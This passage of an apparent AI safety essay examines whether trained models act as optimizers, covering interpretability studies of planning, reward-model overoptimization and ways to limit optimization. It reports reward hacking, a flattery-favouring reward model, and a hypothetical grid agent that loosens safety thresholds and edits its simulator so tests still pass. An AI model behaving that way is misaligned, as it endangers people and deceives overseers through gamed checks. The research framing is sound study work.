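Hägele and colleagues state that language models before reinforcement learning "are dynamical systems, but not optimizers". A dynamical system is anything whose next state follows from its current state by a rule, possibly with some randomness. A language model fits this description because each token it writes becomes part of the text from which it computes the next. A thermostat and gradient descent fit it too. Flint's optimizing systems are also dynamical systems, ones that tend toward a small set of states, so being a dynamical system is no evidence against being an optimizer.

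The second half of the claim depends on what "optimizer" means. Pretraining doesn't give a model a target to reach in the world, and no single goal predicts everything it writes. The model can still continue the record of a chess game with moves that serve a player's goal, as long as such moves fit the text. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an optimizer to search internally. Whether a model does so depends on its mechanism, which we can't determine by calling it "dynamical".

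Hägele and colleagues add that systems which optimize a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, meaning a system picked at random would almost never be one. RobertM replies, quoting an answer by Claude Opus 4.5, that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and that training doesn't pick at random. The researcher in the discussion agreed, and said the point was that developers have to work for every property they want. If so, the argument gives no reason to expect consistent pursuit of a goal to be harder to produce than pursuit of the right goal.

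The tank controller from earlier shows a further weakness. Only one gain, 0.618, exactly minimizes its cost, and a random gain would almost never equal it. But every gain between 0 and 2 brings the tank back to its proper level. Exact optimizers can therefore be extremely rare even when systems that reliably reach the target are common. Systems that reach the target may also be rare when many variables have to be stabilized at once, but that depends on the system and how developers train it.

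### Noise with and without a loop

Hägele and colleagues give a second reason to expect inconsistent failures, which is that variance builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it. The random pushes described earlier add up in the same way. If each has a variance of 1, the total after 100 uncorrected steps is 100. If a loop removes half the accumulated error at each step, the variance v settles where

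v = 0.5² × v + 1

which gives v = 1.33, however long the run. Even a loop that removes only a tenth of the error holds the variance at 5.3.

The same arithmetic doesn't support the conclusion that long tasks must fail incoherently. Suppose each step also adds a small constant error of 0.1, perhaps because the agent slightly misunderstands its task. Without correction, the bias grows in proportion to the number of steps, so its square eventually overtakes the variance:

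| Case | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, no correction | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 100 steps, no correction | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 steps, no correction | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 steps, half the error removed each time | 0.04 | 1.33 | 97% |

In this example, the longest uncorrected run fails in the most consistent way. Adding the loop cuts the error from 11,000 to 1.37 and raises the incoherence from 9% to 97%, so high incoherence can be a sign of good control. In the benchmarks, by contrast, incoherence rose as runs grew longer, so errors there did not simply add up as they do in this example. One likely reason is that a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question can't keep drifting further from the right one.

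Hägele and colleagues doubt that agents can correct much of their noise in the real world, because actions are often irreversible. That is a problem for averaging several attempts, which requires starting again from the same point. Feedback doesn't require this. A thermostat never undoes the heat it has already supplied, and a warehouse agent that orders too much today can order less tomorrow. An agent has a working loop if it can observe the error, its later actions can offset the error, and it actually uses what it observes:

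| Agent's task | What it can observe | Whether later actions can offset an error |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a program that has good tests | Which tests fail | Yes, by editing again |
| Keeping a warehouse stocked | The stock count | Yes, through the next order |
| Reasoning at length with no outside check | Its own earlier steps | Yes, if it notices the mistake |
| Negotiating by email | Replies, often days later | Partly, with a correction or an apology |
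| Deleting files that have no backup | That the files are gone | No |

An agent can also have all the information it needs and fail to use it, like the models in the BioBlue experiments that kept eating while their penalties grew. A feedback loop can only remove errors that its sensor detects. An agent that rereads its own reasoning may repeat a misunderstanding every time, and rereading then reduces its random mistakes but leaves the misunderstanding in place.

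## Looking inside a system for models and search

Several goals and mechanisms could often explain the same behaviour, so the next step is to look inside the system. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a learned optimizer to search through options and represent an objective. A world model is a separate thing to look for, since a weather forecasting program has one but doesn't choose anything. Before examining a particular network, it helps to know what any system that controls something well must contain.

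### Every good regulator

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If that were true in the ordinary sense of "model", good regulation would be proof of a world model.

The proof establishes much less. It defines a good regulator as one that minimizes the outcome's entropy, which means making the outcome as predictable as possible. If a regulator responds to the same state in ways that lead to different outcomes, it could make the outcome more predictable by always producing whichever of them is more common overall. A good regulator therefore produces one outcome for each state. Several responses may lead to that outcome, and a regulator that picks among them at random is just as good, but Conant and Ashby exclude such regulators as unnecessarily complex. The remaining regulators give a fixed response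 to each state, and they call that fixed rule a model.

The theorem therefore covers only some good regulators, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) add that the fixed rule may give the same response to every state. The controller described earlier always pushes an object towards the wall at the end of a track, wherever the object is. By Conant and Ashby's definition, that controller is a model of the track.

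### Cancelling a repeating disturbance

The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham developed in the 1970s, is a more exact result. If a controller for a linear system must completely cancel every disturbance of a given type, even when the system changes slightly, then the controller has to contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances.

Integral control is the simplest case. A constant push d follows the rule d(t+1) = d(t). In the controller described earlier, the running total of past errors, z, follows the same rule once the error is zero, so it can keep cancelling the push.

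Now suppose the push alternates between +1 and −1, so that d(t+1) = −d(t). A controller that only removes half the error at each step leaves the variable swinging 0.67 either side of its target. Adding the earlier integral term reduces this only to 0.65, because a running total is a copy of the wrong process. The controller needs a memory m that changes sign by itself:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − m(t) + d(t)

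m(t+1) = −m(t) + 0.5x(t)

When the controller starts from zero, the errors are 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on. As they shrink, m comes to alternate in the same way as the push and keeps doing so without any input. With a constant push of 1 instead, this controller settles 1.33 away from its target.

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines what counts as a copy. One system models another if every state of the second translates into a state of the first, every state of the first is reached this way, and translating before or after an update gives the same result. Here the translation is m = d, and both m and d change sign at each step. The definition allows trivial models. For example, a clock models the combined system of the clock and the weather, but reading it gives no information about the weather.

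The principle requires the controller to contain a copy of the source of the disturbances, not of the room or tank it acts on. It also applies only when regulation is exact. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) gives the example of an ordinary on/off thermostat, which keeps no running total. The thermostat doesn't regulate temperature exactly, so the principle doesn't apply to it. Versions for nonlinear systems need further assumptions, and Baltieri and colleagues find one of the standard assumptions hard to motivate.

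### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, but they define having a model differently. The observer first chooses a good set, which is all the combined states of the agent and its environment that count as success. A regulating set is a non-empty part of the good set that the combined system never leaves once it is inside. If such a set exists, the agent is a good regulator.

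Suppose a thermostat has two internal states, "on" and "off". At each step, the room warms by 1°C if the thermostat is on and cools by 1°C if it is off. The thermostat then switches on if the room is at 19°C or below, and off if it is at 20°C or above. Success means staying between 18 and 21°C. Two of the possible regulating sets are:

| Regulating set | Temperatures paired with "on" | Temperatures paired with "off" |
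|---|---|---|
| A small one | 19 | 20 |
| The largest one | 18, 19, 20 | 19, 20, 21 |

The observer treats the temperatures paired with a state as what the thermostat "believes" in that state. When the thermostat is on, it believes that the room is at exactly 19°C under the small set, or from 18 to 20°C under the largest. The beliefs update correctly under both interpretations. For example, if the room starts at 18 to 20°C, a step of heating brings it to 19 to 21°C. If the thermostat then switches off, the room must be at 20 or 21°C, which agrees with the belief attached to "off".

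The theorem states that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute beliefs to it in this way, with the beliefs always implying that its goal is met. In this example, the observer can choose between two sets of beliefs for the same thermostat, but can't choose just any beliefs. Reading "on" as "exactly 18°C" fails, because after one step of heating the room is at 19°C and the thermostat is still on.

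The attributed beliefs may also be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one unchanging belief to it, roughly that the door is where it should be. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective who rules out suspects one by one. The beliefs attributed to the detective would change with the evidence and reflect what the detective really knows. Conant and Ashby concluded that engineers should always design a regulator by building a model first. Virgo and colleagues reject that advice because a doorstop works without a model.

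### Shared information

Ruffini's approach is to ask how much information a regulator shares with the world it regulates. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given record, such as a list of hourly temperatures. A regulator usually makes the record simpler. The gap Δ is K for the record without the regulator minus K for the record with it. Let M be the number of bits saved by describing the world and the regulator together instead of separately. Using a prior that favours short programs, Ruffini proves that

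probability of this world and regulator, given the record ≤ C × 2^(M − Δ)

where C is a constant. If the gap is 30 bits, the limit is about 1,000 times lower for a pair that shares 20 bits than for a pair that shares 30. A large gap is therefore evidence that the regulator carries information about its world. The on/off thermostat qualifies, because its design reflects the fact that heating raises the temperature.

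The evidence can be misleading because M can't be larger than the regulator's own description, and some very simple regulators have large effects. Shutting a window turns a recording of traffic into near silence, yet a shut window contains hardly any information about traffic. Such cases are improbable under Ruffini's prior, but everyday examples are easy to find. K also can't be computed exactly, so a tester would have to estimate it with something like a file compressor.

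Ruffini also shows that a successful regulator behaves as if it were minimizing K. He presents this as a description of the regulator, not a mechanism, and the regulator doesn't need to calculate K or anything like it.

### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues start from what an agent can achieve. Their agent is given a goal and acts to reach it. A goal consists of up to n subgoals in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The world has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and its rules don't change. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of every P, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

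√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for n = 51 and 0.03 for n = 501. An agent that reliably achieves longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model.

The proof extracts the model by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose pressing a sticky button sometimes opens a door. A tester tells a robot to press the button 100 times, and the robot can succeed either by turning left first and having the door open at most 60 times, or by turning right first and having it open more than 60 times. A competent robot chooses the side with the more likely result. The tester repeats this with numbers other than 60 and notes where the robot switches sides, which shows roughly how often the button works without looking inside the robot.

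The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P = 0.01 and n = 51, the error can be 0.02, twice the probability. Richens and colleagues prove that there is no guarantee for agents whose goals concern only the next state, because even an optimal agent's choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

They also tested the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. As the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error in the extracted model still fell at about the rate the theorem predicts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to worlds that the agent sees only in part. It also requires less of the agent, which has to handle only goals that combine two alternatives.

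Richens and colleagues claim only that the model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A robot could also have a good world model but plan so badly that the method fails to detect the model.

| Result | What it assumes | What follows | Property or interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | The outcome is as predictable as possible | The simplest good regulators respond to each state in a fixed way | Property, though "model" is a generous name for it |
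| Internal model principle | Exact and robust cancelling of a type of disturbance | The controller contains a copy of the disturbance's source | Property of the controller's internal dynamics |
| Virgo and colleagues | The system can stay within a good set | An observer can attribute consistent beliefs to it | Interpretation, limited by how the system behaves |
| Ruffini | The regulator makes a record simpler | The regulator probably shares information with its world | Property for the information, interpretation for the objective |
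| Richens and colleagues | Near-best success on many multi-step goals | The agent's choices determine a world model | Property of the policy, not of the mechanism |

None of these theorems implies that a system searches or represents an objective. The controller that cancels the alternating push contains a perfect model of its disturbance, but it consists of two lines of arithmetic. Researchers have to examine a trained network to find out whether it searches.

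### Reading activations and changing them

As a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact from these activations, such as the next move in a game. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in some form, but the network may not be using it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future numbers, but writing them takes no planning.

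An intervention tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. If the output changes accordingly, those activations affected it.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network alone. It proposes a move after a single pass over the position. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate from h4.

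The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on the activations for h4, where the rook will land two moves later. Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered version of each position and patched activations from it into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square reduced them by only 0.55 on average.

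The researchers also found a component that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

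This is strong evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them, at least in difficult puzzles. It isn't yet evidence of search, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and didn't test whether the network compares that line with others. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. That is closer to search, though how far ahead the network looks varies greatly with the position.

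Finding an algorithm in a network doesn't guarantee that the output follows it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, while 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When they adjusted the activations to counter this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

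These puzzles are also evidence about whether the network represents an objective. Its developers trained a second output to predict the result of the game. In 97% of the puzzles, that output estimated a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. The network can therefore estimate something very like the objective of chess, but its choice of move doesn't reliably follow the estimate. The complete engine is a clearer case of an optimizer, because its search program explores moves and uses the estimate to compare them.

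### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a Sokoban agent whose developers had not given it a world model or a planning program. The agent runs its network three times before each move.

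They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The probes did far better on the agent's activations than on the board itself, so the agent had already computed much of this information. Together, the predictions form a map of arrows that usually traces routes from boxes to targets.

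To test whether the agent follows the map, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. They changed its activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the first arrow along the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route:

| Layer changed | Agent's own path | Agent's path, random change | Box's path | Box's path, random change |
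|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The baseline was random changes of similar size. These varied a lot, so the first-layer result for boxes is the weakest. Overall, the agent clearly uses the plan that the probes detect.

The evidence for search is less complete. Bush and colleagues watched plans grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, with several routes growing at once. In some levels, the agent first planned an attractive route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When they made the agent wait five steps before its first move, its plans became more accurate. The agent began to benefit from waiting at about the point in training when its plans became readable. A search would produce all of these results, but the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes from examples,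 and nobody has identified the activations that hold a plan's score.

### Planned rhymes in language models

Hanna and Ameisen (Ameisen works at Anthropic) describe a 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. Given a first line about grabbing a carrot that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found a representation of "rabbit" that was active before the model wrote the second line. Changing this representation changed both the final word and the words leading up to it.

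Hanna and Ameisen use this result to define planning without visible reasoning. A model plans forward if it represents a future word and the representation causes it to write that word. It plans backward if the representation also causes it to write earlier words that prepare for the later one. They count a model as planning only if it does both.

The researchers tested Qwen-3, a family of open models, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should continue with "an accountant", so it has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". The version with 14 billion parameters usually chose correctly, while the smallest versions always wrote "a". In the 14-billion version, features for accounting were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and making them five times stronger corrected many failures. The effect was much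 weaker when the researchers prevented the rest of the network from responding. The accounting features therefore work partly through other features that select the article.

The same models planned much less in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of a different rhyme. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while they rhymed correctly in about 60% of couplets without the intervention. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't make it more likely. The models produced it just as often when the researchers replaced those words with the ones written for the old rhyme. Qwen-3 therefore planned forward but showed little sign of planning backward.

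Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found an even larger difference between what a probe can read and what a model uses. In the largest models of three open families, probes could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers then replaced the activations there with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of completions. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, because those models relied on the last word of the first line throughout. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a margin of about 15 points either way, but the difference between the models is much larger than that margin.

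When the model plans a rhyme, it represents a target rather than an objective function. An objective function would score every possible ending, whereas "rabbit" is a single ending that the line has to reach. The planned rhyme is closer to Ngo's idea of a goal as a picture of the desired result. The experiments also don't show the model comparing complete lines and keeping the best.

Both studies found stronger signs of planning in larger models, and today's leading models are far more capable than any they tested. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage planning more than pretraining does. In pretraining, a model that writes "a" too early still receives the correct text for its next prediction, while in reinforcement learning it has to continue from its own mistake.

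### Maps and plans in a language model agent

Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the model in their grid navigation study, described earlier in the discussion of useless keys. They trained a probe to read what GPT-OSS-20B represents as being in each square just before it starts to reason. The probe was right for about 70 to 76% of squares, depending on the size of the grid. It located the agent and the goal approximately, usually within two squares, but recovered the walls poorly. This internal map was a less accurate copy of the full grid in the prompt, which the model could still look up.

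A blurred map inside the model could explain some of the agent's mistakes, because a wrong move on the real grid might be the right move on that map. On average, 82.5% of the agent's actions were optimal on the decoded map. Of the actions that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% were optimal on the decoded map. Some of those matches must be coincidence, since there are only four possible moves and often two of them are optimal. The real grid also predicted the agent's actions slightly better than the decoded map did.

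The team then tried to read the agent's next ten moves from its activations all at once. A probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterward. For sequences of five moves or more, the probe did better before the model reasoned, but its success rate for five moves was only 7.3%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The activations therefore contain information about the next move and weaker information about the moves after it.

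Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked did not change the agent's behavior. Its behavior changed only when the researchers replaced all layers at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the action. The study is therefore good evidence that the model represents its surroundings, but it doesn't show whether the agent uses the map that the probe reads.

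### The missing objective

| System | World model | Search over options | Represented objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's network | Yes, of future moves | Partial evidence | Estimates who will win, but its moves don't reliably follow the estimate |
| Sokoban agent | Yes, of the effects of its own moves | Likely, from examples of plans it revised | Not found |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, couplets | Not tested | Not shown | A target word |
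| Qwen-3, "a" or "an" | Not tested | Not shown | A target word |
| GPT-OSS-20B, grids | A rough map, perhaps unused | Not shown | The goal's location, perhaps unused |

No study in the table has found both a search and the objective it serves, so none has shown that a network is a learned optimizer in Hubinger's sense. The Sokoban study comes closest, but its interventions changed only the agent's route. The agent still put every box on a target, so its goal was unchanged.

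To test directly for a represented objective, researchers could look for activations that track how good each plan is. They could then raise this score for a poor plan and see whether the agent adopts it. They could also try to change what the score rewards, for instance by making the agent prefer to keep boxes off the targets. If one such change redirected the agent in levels it had never seen, the result would be hard to explain without a represented objective. If researchers needed a new change for every level, they would probably be editing plans again.

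A system may contain a search even if investigators find none in the model's activations. An agent that drafts several plans and picks one is searching in its text. The rhyme experiments would not detect this kind of search because they examine what a model computes without writing it down. Investigators should therefore probe the network, read the agent's drafts and notes, and check any program that chooses among its answers.

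## Deciding whether to maximize a quantity or hold it at a level

Developers may not know what objective a trained model represents, if any, but they choose the targets they train it on. A target can be to make a quantity as high or as low as possible, or to hold it at a certain level. A delivery company can look for the shortest route, because distance is easy to measure and no route is too short. A warehouse manager may want to keep 200 units of a part in stock, and 2,000 would be too many. Training a chat model on a reward model's scores is harder to classify. No answer is too good, but the scores reliably identify good answers only when they resemble the ones in the reward model's training data.

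### Goodhart's law

The usual wording of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The following example is adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). A chat model answers a question in one of three ways. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the answer's true quality, plus 0.4 if the answer flatters the user:

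| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 49% | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Vague | 49% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Flattering but poor | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score ranks the two common answers correctly, and a tester who read 50 random answers would expect to find only one that was flattering. But an optimizer that always picks the highest-scoring answer returns the flattering one every time, which lowers the average quality from 0.74 to 0.40.

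### Measuring overoptimization

Overoptimization means pushing a stand-in measure so far that the thing it stands for gets worse. To measure it, researchers need the true score at every stage, which would take a huge number of human ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those picks. They then optimized a language model to score highly on the smaller models.

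The stand-in's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, these curves fit the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β ln d)

Here α reflects the early gains and β how quickly they turn into losses. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 150 drafts. At d = 4, or about 24 million drafts, the gain has fallen to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

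Part of the shortfall comes from noise. If the stand-in's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average only half of any apparent gain is real. Such noise can't make the true score fall, however. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, so it keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

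Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for similar changes in score, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method isn't necessarily safe for the other.

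The experiment does not capture any difference between what people choose and what they want, because it defines the gold model's choices as correct. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not.

### Later results

The same kind of curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on preference data, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that overoptimization can begin before such a model finishes its first pass through the training data.

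Newer training often grades answers with rubrics, which are lists of criteria. In a medical run from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score on unfamiliar questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, although the training score had kept rising. In a science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that gains in the stand-in's score can come disproportionately from answers that exploit it, so a rising reward curve may reflect the exploit spreading.

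Overoptimization doesn't always happen, though. It depends on whether the errors in the score favour the answers that optimization selects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount. The model still ranks every answer correctly, so picking the highest-scoring one does no harm. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found conditions under which the true score only improves, only declines, or declines before improving.

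Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their model, the gain in true score is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of the true scores, K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If pM is 1,000, the data can support a budget of about 7.6 nats. Ten times as much data raises this to 9.9 nats and the largest possible gain by only 14%. A larger budget adds nothing to the limit and risks overoptimization. The researchers repeated Gao's experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted form explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

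### The case for a limit on optimization

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI need to limit optimization because they can't know when it will start to do harm. They begin with the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, their term for the belief that a trained model achieves the best possible value of its objective. Three errors prevent this. The network can't represent every function, its training data are only a sample of what it will encounter, and the training algorithm stops before it finds the best parameters. None of these errors can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all three are zero.

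Even a perfectly trained model would be following a stand-in for what the developers want, since nobody can write all of that down. Maier and colleagues cite recent mathematical work suggesting that the outcome depends on how often the stand-in is very wrong compared with how often the true value is very high. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one draft in a million. This hardly matters when it picks the best of ten drafts, but if it picks from ten million, the winner is almost certain to be one of the overrated ones. The selection is then useless if such drafts are of average quality, and harmful if they tend to be bad. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose systems, because the objectives of these systems leave so much unspecified.

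The premise about training is almost certainly true, but it is weak, since an error of one part in a billion is enough to satisfy it. Missing an imperfect objective can also be an advantage. Maier and colleagues list early stopping as a source of error, and later recommend it as a way to limit optimization. The claim that harm is the default is a judgement that has not been proved, because the mathematical work covers only particular families of distributions, and Maier and colleagues say that nobody can know the relevant distribution for human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the conditions under which optimizing a stand-in stays safe among the most important open problems in its field.

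Developers may also notice a breaking point they couldn't have predicted. In the medical run, someone watching the gold score could have stopped training near step 240. This works only if there is a second measure that the optimizer isn't exploiting and people can undo the mistakes. It would fail with an agent that can fool both measures or whose first serious mistake is irreversible, the case that worries Maier and colleagues most. But their remedy has a similar difficulty. They suggest stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, or using a model too small to optimize further, but it is hard to leave a margin when nobody can locate the breaking point.

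### When a fixed objective provably leads to catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a stronger conclusion from stricter assumptions. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of the actions that led to them. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of the outcomes two robots would produce. One robot has an untrained network and knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes, so it falls over and does no harm. The other is superintelligent and maximizes an arbitrary objective, so it may rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

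Suppose a very capable agent knows how the world works and maximizes an objective that its designer fixed in advance. To keep the result above the threshold, the objective must contain at least this much information about what the designer wants:

bits needed ≥ D / a

Here a is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the outcome that is easiest to reach. D is a KL divergence that grows as the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective approaches zero. If the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective is worth about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 4 million bits. A yes-or-no comparison supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons, which is expensive but possible.

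Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far too large to meet. An outcome in their model is a complete history of everything the agent will observe, and they suggest describing one might take terabytes. Most histories are also unattainable, so the objective has to cover millions or billions of alternatives. The practical conclusion depends on these informal estimates.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups whose members have equal value. They argue that a stays tiny if similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. But some preferences, such as "keep the power on", cover outcomes that differ in almost every other way. If an agent can nearly always reach at least one such group, a is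 close to 1 and the requirement shrinks to D.

Misdirected optimization can do more harm in Marklund's setting than in Aouad's, because the starting point is much better than a typical reachable outcome. In Aouad's model, an optimizer with no information about the true scores picks an average response, which is no worse than what the original model would have written. That model better fits a program that ranks drafts from a well-behaved chat model. Marklund's example is a coding agent that manages a power grid. The agent is rewarded for reducing outages, so it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

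Marklund and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't directly cover most current systems, because a model with frozen parameters isn't explicitly maximizing an objective when people use it. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that keeps learning what its designer wants. Within the theory, they show that weaker optimization can help. For any amount of information, however small, some combination of objective and optimization level does better than the harmless starting point, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, establishes that a good level exists but doesn't provide a method for finding it.

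### Ways to optimize less

A KL penalty lets a model raise its score but charges it for moving away from the original model. For each answer, training uses

reward = score − β × ln(new probability / original probability)

where a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. In the example with three answers, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

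A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction q of the actions a trusted source would take. If q is a tenth, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted source. Expected harm is the sum of each action's harm times its probability, so it can rise at most tenfold, however inaccurate the scores are.

Satisficing means accepting any option that is good enough. One version draws answers from the original model and stops at the first one that scores at least 0.5.

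| Method | Accurate | Vague | Flattering | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.82 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Quantilizer, top tenth | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 |
| First answer scoring at least 0.5 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.88 |
| Maximizer | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

The effect of a KL penalty depends on its strength. Gao and colleagues found that adding one didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, so it worked much like stopping early, though they thought this might depend on their training settings. A limit on average divergence also gives weak protection against rare disasters. If the original model writes a certain kind of answer once in 400 times, making it write only that kind requires a divergence of about 6 nats. A limit of 10 nats would allow the same change for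 a kind of answer it writes once in 22,000 times.

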